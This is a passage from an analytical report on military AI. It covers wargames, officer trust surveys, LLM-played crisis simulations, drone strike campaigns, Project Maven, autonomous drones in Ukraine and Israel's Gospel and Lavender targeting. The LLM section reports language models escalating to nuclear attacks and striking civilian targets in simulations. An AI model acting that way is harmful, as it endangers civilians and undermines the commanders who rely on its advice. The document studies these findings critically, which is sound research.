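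In the wargame, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States held a large naval exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China's AI system then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the Americans could not see the point of it. When the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the uncrewed aircraft.

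Nobody had died up to that point. Japan and the United States then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The US side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa account puts more weight on other causes. The Americans didn't understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk. The decisive step, sinking the submarine, seems to have been a deliberate choice by people who had lost patience. The game is therefore better evidence for misunderstanding between people and machines than for the flash war described earlier.

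The RAND game also shows how the restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games might end. He measured the response to the loss of one drone and warned that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response. In the RAND game, China attacked several uncrewed targets, and the eventual response killed a submarine's crew. RAND suggests that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's findings, because an enemy who expects little retaliation for destroying a drone has less reason not to attack it.

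Players also used autonomy as a signal. During the naval exercise, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode. In principle this shows commitment, because an automatic defence will fire even if its owner hesitates. China watched but took no other action. An enemy may be unable to see such a setting, and may not believe an announcement about it.

RAND inferred from the game that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people have time to reconsider and losing a machine matters less than losing a person. The reverse arrangement, in which machines decide and people are in the line of fire, is more dangerous. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

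All of this comes from a single game. It shows that a path from a naval exercise to a missile battle is plausible, but not how likely it is. Running a hundred games would give a better estimate of what players do in that scenario, but not of how often real governments get into such a crisis, because the designers chose the scenario for its danger. Lin-Greenberg adds that low stakes and short timetables can make players take more risks than they would in reality.

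### When a rival's AI is unknown

CSIS, which had criticised flash-war scenarios for being untested, ran a more controlled experiment in early 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green State, whose ally has a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. The organisers had secretly scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated from a crisis to limited strikes and then to attacks on airfields and early-warning radars. A random half of the players received an intelligence estimate of how Purple used AI, while the other half knew only that Purple had AI.

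In the first round, the informed and uninformed players did not differ significantly in the overall forcefulness of their responses, although the informed players chose the mildest type of signal ten times and the uninformed players only four. Their estimates of nuclear risk did not differ significantly either. The clearest effect came in the last round, when the uninformed players chose a stronger conventional attack. They argued that "escalating to de-escalate" would make up for what they did not know.

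With so few players, a test could easily miss a moderate effect, so the similar results in the early rounds are only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The experiment varied what players knew about the enemy's AI, but not the AI's speed. Purple followed its script regardless of what Green did, so the two sides couldn't escalate in response to each other.

Players who knew about Purple's AI considered disrupting the systems that supported its decisions, partly to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. But CSIS warns that blinding an opponent could trigger an automated nuclear response.

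### What makes officers trust AI

Commanders will act on a machine's advice faster if they trust it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

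Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise, a difference of less than half a point on the original scale. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. They also preferred some human control to full autonomy, and trusted technology more when it was under international regulation. Lushenko had expected regulation to increase trust, partly because international rules might spread the responsibility if something went wrong.

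These preferences are sensible, but the officers knew how precise the technology was, which a commander often doesn't. A real system can badly overstate its own accuracy, as the experimental Air Force tool did. Speed wasn't among the nine features. Lushenko set out to study trust in AI for high-level decisions, but his scenarios describe battlefield technology, with a platform and a casualty count. An officer might trust a precise drone and still doubt a program that recommends starting a war.

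Officers may also act differently under pressure than their stated views on trust suggest. They might defer to a machine as readily as the participants in the simulated drone strikes did.

### Language models as simulated leaders

Researchers have also replaced the human players with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The best-known early study is by Rivera and colleagues (2024), and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes it in detail. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that all of them were prone to sudden escalation. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

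Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment to see whether simple changes would help. They deliberately chose a small model, Mistral-7B, with little safety training. They lowered its *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are. Separately, they added short instructions to think privately about its strategy before acting. In one version they told it to balance its aims against the risk of an unwanted reaction, and in another to consider how to de-escalate. The scores below are averages over ten simulations, and higher numbers mean more escalation.

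| Setting | Escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the original settings, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten simulations. With the de-escalation instruction, they took none. The countries still became more hostile as the days passed, but the score on the last day was about 40 percent lower than with the original settings.

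Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their result can also support more caution. Adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words cut the score by more than half, and a careless or aggressive instruction of the same length might raise it just as much. The scoring also did not account for whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have done very well.

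Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 to study which targets the models chose. All three attacked civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 0.9 times. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. The average expected civilian toll of the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, on Drinkall's scale. Newer models have since replaced these three, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

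Wargames played by language models are not good evidence about how human commanders would behave. A model has no soldiers to lose or career to protect, and it can't be frightened or exhausted. Ten runs of one model are also less informative than ten commanders, because every run reflects the same system's tendencies. The results depend heavily on the model and its settings, so a researcher could get cautious or reckless decisions by choosing a different model. Time pressure is particularly hard to simulate, because telling a model that it has ten minutes to decide doesn't take away any of its thinking time.

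The most direct way to compare people with models is to give them the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave 107 national security experts and model-simulated players a fictional confrontation between the United States and China, and reported differences in how the two groups behaved.

The simulations are more useful as tests of the models. In March 2025 the Pentagon awarded a contract for Thunderforge, a system that uses language models to draft military plans and run automated wargames of possible actions. If the model in such a system tends to favour attacking, it could fill a commander's shortlist with aggressive options before anyone has discussed whether to fight. Elbaum and Panter's changes could reduce that tendency, but staff would first have to know about it, then repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions changed.

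## Striking without troops on the ground: remote campaigns and the war in Ukraine

Wargames and surveys measure how people say they would respond to an incident. Real campaigns show how often governments use force when they don't have to send troops, and how much they know about the people they hit. The longest record comes from US strikes on al-Qaeda and allied groups in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States had few or no troops.

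### How far drones extended US reach

Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) sets out counts by New America, a Washington research centre, for most of Barack Obama's presidency.

| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia | Civilians killed in all three (minimum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 98 |
| 2010 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 2011 | 72 | 12 | 4 | 53 |
| 2012 | 48 | 56 | 2 | 20 |
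| 2013 | 26 | 25 | 2 | 20 |
| 2014 | 22 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| 2015 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| 2016, to 9 June | 3 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

Drones carried out about 95 percent of these 514 strikes. The counts are approximate because the CIA ran the Pakistan campaign in secret. New America counts 100 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, Long War Journal's *2017* (2018) lists 117, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in figures published by Airwars, counts 128. All three put the peak in 2010 and count only three strikes in 2016. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) lists 48 strikes in Pakistan under George W. Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 in Donald Trump's first year, with none since mid-2018.

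Without drones, the US probably would not have attacked many of these targets at all. The Pakistani tribal areas are mountainous, and Pakistan was formally an ally that would not have accepted US infantry there. Pervez Musharraf, its president until 2008, later said he had allowed strikes only on isolated targets his own forces couldn't reach in time. A Reaper drone can circle over a house for most of a day, and if it crashes there is no crew to rescue.

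Drones still needed a runway and some degree of consent. In November 2011 NATO forces killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border. Pakistan then took over an airfield the Americans had used for drones, and the strikes stopped for about two months.

In other cases the alternative to a remote strike was a raid, which can be worse for both troops and civilians. US special forces attacked an al-Qaeda position in Yemen in January 2017, and one of them died. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, counted 20 civilians killed, including an eight-year-old US citizen, according to *Trump Significantly Escalated Strikes and Raids in Yemen*.

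The United States could also hit remote places before it had many drones. New America classes both 2009 strikes in Yemen as non-drone attacks, and at least one used a missile. Together they killed at least 41 civilians, more than two-fifths of that year's total for all three countries. Unlike a missile fired from far away, a drone lets its crew watch the target first and wait for a better moment.

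But drones alone don't explain how many civilians died. The type of aircraft used in Pakistan was much the same in 2009 and 2014, yet at least 57 civilians died in 54 strikes in 2009, and none are recorded in 22 strikes in 2014. Better intelligence and stricter rules may both have helped. In 2013 Obama issued guidance that required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The guidance can't be the whole explanation, because civilian deaths in Pakistan had already fallen to four in 48 strikes in 2012.

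### What happened when the rules loosened

Yemen is the clearest example of how rules can affect the number of strikes. In early 2017 the Trump administration labelled three provinces "areas of active hostilities", which made it easier for commanders to order attacks. Within a month of the first reports of this change, US forces had carried out 30 strikes, nearly as many as in all of 2016, according to Airwars. Airwars' *Eroding Transparency* (2020) counts 133 declared strikes and ground actions in Yemen in 2017, but only 48 between then and the report's publication in October 2020. The drones' capabilities did not change enough to explain either the rise or the fall.

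Trump signed a similar directive for southern Somalia on 30 March 2017. The text is secret, but according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), it reportedly let US forces target anyone they were "reasonably certain" belonged to an armed group, even someone who was not fighting at the time. It also reportedly made civilian deaths acceptable if the law of war allowed them. Semafor adds that the new rules moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower-ranking commanders. This shortens the targeting cycle without any new software, since fewer people have to agree.

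Accounts differ on how far the standard fell. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who commanded US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targets "changed dramatically". He told Amnesty International that in some areas US forces now treated every man of military age seen with known members of al-Shabaab, the main Somali insurgent group, as a legitimate target. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, replied that this did not accurately describe its standards. Bolduc had left that post before the strikes that Amnesty International investigated.

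Strikes and raids in Somalia rose from 13 in 2016 to 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to New America figures in Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019). AFRICOM counted 63 airstrikes in 2019, a record at the time, and 124 in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (2026). The 2025 surge followed a loosening of the rules, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The total for 2026 had reached at least 104 by 1 December.

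Rules were only one influence on how often the US struck. The War Horse notes that the Obama administration had already widened the authority to strike in Somalia in 2016, to protect American and African troops there. The 2017 directive also had no immediate effect. By the Bureau's count, 30 of the year's first 32 strikes came in July or later. A permissive rule lets commanders strike more often, but they also need intelligence, aircraft and a reason to attack.

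### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, sent its first image-recognition software to a US base in Somalia in December 2017. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis of the two years on either side of that deployment. The counts in the first three rows below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

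| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Recorded civilian deaths rose 3.2-fold, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths are due to the higher number of deaths per strike.

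The increase in strikes began too early for Maven to be the main cause. Most of it came in the summer of 2017, after the rules changed but before the software arrived. If the Bureau's count is a fair guide to Airwars' count, about 30 of the 64 strikes before Maven fell in the last five or six months before it arrived. That is between five and six a month, compared with fewer than two a month before July 2017. In the two years after Maven arrived, the average was 6.4 a month.

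The higher death rate per strike is harder to dismiss, but the numbers are small, at about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) in the earlier period and about 32 of 153 (a little over one in five) in the later one. If the true share of harmful strikes was the same in both periods, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Looser rules would be expected to raise the share, but so would more attention from journalists and human rights groups, who may have found deaths that would have gone unrecorded earlier.

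Some of the best-documented deaths also predate the software. Amnesty International investigated five incidents in which 14 civilians died. Five of these civilians died in October and November 2017, including three farmers who had been irrigating their fields at night and were camping beside a road. Their behaviour may have looked suspicious from the air, but farmers in that region often work at night, and people living nearby could have explained this.

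Shabibi concedes much of this, naming the looser rules, the lower approval level and heavier use of contractors as other causes. Shabibi also says that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes it nearly impossible to isolate Maven's effect. The article's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, does hold. Supporters of such software often promise greater precision, but the death rate in Somalia did not fall. It might have risen further without Maven, but nobody has shown that. A real test would compare strikes made with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the data to do this.

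The early software was weak. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Manson also writes that in Somalia "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" as in better-known wars, presumably meaning the risks to the programme.

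Maven's part in one attack is known. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who ordered the attack misjudged who was in it. US troops were nearby but busy with the raid.

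### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Drone crews can watch someone for hours and still misidentify him. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal. Three days later, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected a second bomber to use. Drone crews found one and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid charity. He gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water, which the people watching mistook for explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, they fired a missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

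The Pentagon at first said it had prevented an attack. Reporters in Kabul then spoke to Ahmadi's relatives, colleagues and employer, and on 17 September the Pentagon admitted all ten dead were civilians. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the inquiry, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and said a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch.

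A simple calculation shows how eight hours of watching can make a mistake more likely. Each new observation should change the odds that a man is a bomber by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often a bomber would do this than an innocent person:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is initially a 1 percent chance that the driver is a bomber. Aid workers load containers and give people lifts at least as often as bombers do, so seeing ten such acts should not raise that chance. But if nervous analysts treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber, ten acts multiply the odds by 1,024, and the chance appears to be 91 percent. The analysts would grow more confident as they watched more video of this kind, even though it gave them no more evidence that the driver was a bomber.

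The crews needed a different kind of evidence, such as what somebody could learn by asking the charity who drove its car, but by then the remaining US troops were confined to the airport. Watching for even longer may not have helped. In January 2015, a strike in Pakistan killed an American and an Italian hostage. US officials said that they had watched the compound for hundreds of hours without learning that al-Qaeda was holding the two men inside.

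People, rather than targeting software, made the mistakes in Kabul. Software might even have helped, for example by alerting the crew to the child, but only if the warning came early enough for someone to stop the missile. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by CNA, a US research centre that works for the military, argues that debates about military AI have concentrated on the duty not to attack civilians and neglected the duty to take active precautions to protect them.

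### Drones compared with crewed aircraft

Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst, found that a drone strike in Afghanistan was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. He used classified US military data on airstrikes from mid-2010 to mid-2011, and his results were made public in 2013. One would expect drones to harm fewer civilians, because their crews can watch for longer than a jet pilot and don't have to worry about being shot down.

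Training may account for part of the gap. By that stage of the war, commanders had given jet pilots clear instructions and practice in avoiding civilian casualties, and Lewis thought drone crews needed more of both. The missions may also have differed. If commanders sent drones mainly after individuals who lived among civilians, and jets mainly against fighters in open country, the drones would look worse even if their crews were equally careful. Outsiders can't check this because the underlying data remain secret.

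Lewis's data are about 15 years old, so the factor of ten is a poor guide to today's drone crews. The result is still strong evidence against the assumption that a better view is enough to protect civilians. A jet pilot supporting troops in Afghanistan could often talk to a controller on the ground who could see the target, while a drone crew looking for targets on its own relied much more on the camera.

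### What onboard tracking changes in Ukraine

The link between drone and crew was rarely in danger in the US campaigns, but in Ukraine both sides attack such links constantly. Small drones that pilots steer by live video do much of the killing at the front. A jammer near the target can drown out the radio signal, and the drone may also lose contact as it drops behind trees or a hill. In either case, the video tends to cut out in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it.

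Onboard tracking lets a drone continue towards its target by itself if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone still isn't an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. If each drone has the same independent chance of a hit, the expected number needed for one hit is:

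drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

So a unit would need five to ten drones per target without the guidance and fewer than two with it. These are wartime estimates made without a controlled comparison. Pilots may use tracking mostly in good weather against clear targets, which would exaggerate its benefit. But even half the reported improvement would matter a great deal to a unit short of pilots and drones.

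Autonomous guidance lets more drones complete their strikes, but it doesn't make them fly faster or help anyone find targets sooner. It also means that the pilot's last view of the target comes earlier in the attack. At 20 metres a second, a drone that loses its link a kilometre from the target flies for another 50 seconds. If soldiers raise a white flag or an ambulance pulls up in that time, the pilot can neither see it nor call off the attack.

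An army can avoid this despite jamming by using drones that trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026) that such drones now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 percent. The pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and every drone still needs its own pilot.

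That last point matters because Ukraine is short of soldiers. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) attributes the push for more autonomy in drones and ground robots to this shortage, and reports that one National Guard unit, Lasar's Group, wants a single operator to run a whole raid of five bombers. Better cables wouldn't remove the pressure for more autonomy or enable one operator to watch five video feeds closely at once.

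The targeted side also adapts. In *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", LB.ua, 2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may become less effective against drones with AI guidance, and what dummy targets can do. A plywood tank can attract a drone that searches for tank shapes. It may also fool a human pilot, though a pilot may notice that it hasn't moved for a week.

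### Long-range drones and ground robots

Ukraine has used drones to reach targets that it could hardly have attacked otherwise. On 1 June 2025 its security service struck Russian bombers at several airbases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near the bases. Pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile networks, and software could finish the approach if the signal failed.

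Ukraine says the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. It greatly extended the country's reach, but speed contributed little to this, and it depended on people inside Russia who got the lorries into place. The targets also suited the software, because a large bomber on a runway is easy to distinguish from other objects and has no civilian use.

Ukraine also regularly sends larger drones hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes more than a thousand, to hit oil refineries and arms factories. Russia jams satellite navigation along the way. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") describes how AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct course under jamming. Planners choose a refinery days ahead, so these strikes are closer to deliberate targeting than to searching for targets in flight. The software mainly has to find a known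 building, which is much easier than deciding whether an unknown person is a fighter.

Closer to the front, wheeled and tracked robots have taken over some of the infantry's most dangerous journeys. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* cites a Defence Ministry figure of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026. Even spread over a full year, that would be more than 550 a day. The outlet is backed by the Ukrainian government, and the figure doesn't measure how many soldiers would otherwise have made those trips. Still, soldiers die carrying ammunition forward and wounded men back under constant drone attack, so sending robots instead can save lives.

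Robots also fight, though less often. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People controlled the machines from a distance, so the attack was more remote than autonomous.

### Who makes the final choice

By late 2026 some drones in Ukraine could find and hit a target without a person choosing it. The headline of Martyshchenko's *Знайшов* ("Found"), a Radio Svoboda report on how Ukrainian forces use AI, describes a drone that finds a target and hits it "without an operator". One soldier praises the software for spotting a target from a kilometre away and drawing a box around it when "you may not even see this target".

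Such a box can weaken human control even when a person still has to approve the strike. If the pilot approves it without being able to make out the object, he or she is trusting the software, much as participants trusted the robot in the simulated drone strikes, and nobody has independently checked the target.

Russia is moving in the same direction. In August 2026 Katola reported, in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small, widely sold AI computer, in the drone's wreckage. The object-recognition software was unencrypted, so they could read which objects it was set to detect. This is unusually good evidence that the drone could select targets, but the software alone wouldn't prove that it did so on that flight, because a pilot could have marked the target before the link was lost.

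UNN reported in September 2026 that autonomous drone technology still could not fully replace the operator. An autonomous drone works best where almost anything that moves is an enemy, such as a road behind Russian lines that civilians have left. Over a town, the same software would have to distinguish enemies from buses, ambulances and people on bicycles.

Some Ukrainian developers have chosen not to make their weapons fully autonomous. DevDroid makes a remotely operated machine gun that detects and follows people automatically. The company's head told the BBC in 2025 that it could also enable automatic fire but had not, because the gun might shoot Ukrainian soldiers. He wanted more experience from the front before deciding when it would be safe. Soldiers on the two sides can be hard to tell apart because they may wear similar clothing, use the same vehicles and be covered in the same mud.

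Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, also gave the BBC a legal and moral reason. He said an automated weapon might fail to recognise civilians or soldiers who want to surrender, so a person should make the final decision in such cases. The developers' caution about friendly fire is probably more durable, since it serves the army's own interests. But that caution would disappear if the software became good at telling friend from enemy, which wouldn't help it recognise a surrender.

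McAuliffe, in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), doubts that restraint will last and worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the Ukrainian view, that of a country trying to balance ethics against survival. In Ukraine, the pressure to delegate decisions to machines seems to come more from broken radio links and too few soldiers than from the fear of being too slow that Horowitz describes.

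### What still needs people on the spot

Strikes can kill fighters and destroy equipment, but the enemy can come back to a village unless someone occupies it afterwards. In Puntland, in northern Somalia, local ground troops backed by air power retook 98 percent of the Cal Miskaad mountains, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Semafor describes al-Shabaab, further south, as still resilient in the territory it holds, despite the record number of strikes. The two campaigns differ in many ways, including the enemy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ground troops.

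Remote strike campaigns often involve another force's troops on the ground. New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* examined 19 strikes and found that many seemed to support Somali offensives or followed attacks on military bases. Somali soldiers faced ground combat risks that the American crews did not.

Robots may be able to hold a little ground. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said one robot with a heavy machine gun defended a position for 45 days, though people had to reload and maintain it. Defending a trench is much simpler than governing a town, where somebody has to search houses, protect residents and work out who can be trusted.

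Remote forces also struggle to learn whom they have killed. On 1 April 2018 a US drone hit a pickup truck near El Buur in Somalia. AFRICOM first reported five dead "terrorists" and no civilians. A year after the strike it admitted killing a woman and a child. They were Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter Mariam. Luul's brother Qasim heard the explosions seconds after he reached a house in El Buur, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023), which supported a later investigation. The Pentagon's inquiry acknowledged the deaths but found that the crew had followed standard procedures.

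Sometimes it isn't clear who carried out a strike. An appendix to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) lists 329 likely US strikes from Airwars' records, of which AFRICOM claimed 245. The other 84 could be undeclared military strikes, CIA strikes or the work of another country.

Independent investigators face some of the same limits. The Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia killed no civilians in 2017, while Amnesty International found credible evidence of several civilian deaths that year. But Amnesty's researchers couldn't visit the sites, which al-Shabaab controlled, so they interviewed witnesses elsewhere or by phone. In 2025 AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for its strikes, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). In early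 2025, AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* recorded a new investigation into the El Buur strike, nearly seven years after it happened. Information from outside organisations had prompted the investigation.

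## High-volume targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel used software to process thousands of targets in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did the same in Iran in 2026. Both began with target lists that their staffs had compiled over years, so it is hard to tell how much of the pace was due to the software. The best clues come from what happened when the lists began to run out.

### What the Gospel and Lavender did

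Before the war in Gaza, the Israeli military kept a "target bank" of precise coordinates, sometimes down to the floor of an apartment building. Analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished in December 2024. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the air force bombed so many of these targets that the bank ran low. The military then used a system called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) to refill it.

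The Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. It then proposes the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging above a buried rocket. A former officer said such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

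Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but it doesn't explain the pace of the bombing. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day since the war began. At 100 a day, the Gospel would have produced only 2,700 new targets in that time. Either its output had grown far beyond that rate since Kohavi gave his figure, or most of the 12,000 came from elsewhere, including the old target bank. The Gospel's clearest contribution was to let Israel keep bombing at that pace when it would otherwise have run short of targets.

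A second system, Lavender, scores people. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones or addresses. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names.

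Intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The officers said the army approved the list for general use about two weeks into the war. From then on, one officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name. He mainly checked that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name probably meant a mistake.

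Listening for a man's voice could catch few of the likely errors. B. said militants often gave their phones to a son or brother. The reviewer then heard a man's voice and approved a strike on the wrong man.

The 10 percent error rate could also vary with the threshold for targeting. B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors were shouting for more targets. Checking 300 names would estimate the error rate to within about three or four percentage points, but only for the threshold in use at the time. If Gaza had 30,000 militants, a list of 37,000 would include at least 7,000 other people, or 19 percent, even if Lavender found every militant. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. Someone who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data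 as "Hamas operatives".

### Twenty seconds or five hours

The Israeli military denies most of this. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that analysts must examine every target independently.

The first claim is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The second claim may well describe the rules accurately, but soldiers don't always follow them.

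The Washington Post later found that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Early in the war, the Israeli military reduced the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

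Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in their study of West Point cadets. They conclude that earlier reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The Post's article supports the second conclusion without stating it. Reviewers were told that little checking was needed, which was a bigger problem than a lack of time. One officer defended the limited checking to +972 Magazine, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time.

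The article doesn't disprove the 20-second figure, though. Confirming that a voice is male takes about that long, and the Post's source described the same check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that targeting procedures probably vary between sectors and commanders, so one team could have spent hours on a target while another spent seconds.

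If commanders' rules were the main cause, giving reviewers more time would change little, because a reviewer who only has to check for a man's voice doesn't need it. The senior commanders who could have changed the rules lacked some of the information they needed. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm.

### How many bystanders a strike could kill

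Commanders also decided how many civilians could die alongside each target. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said that the accepted number in 2014 was one civilian for a senior militant. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that it was 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks of the Gaza war. The army often bombed these men at home at night because they were easiest to find there. The IDF says that it assesses every strike individually and doesn't attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

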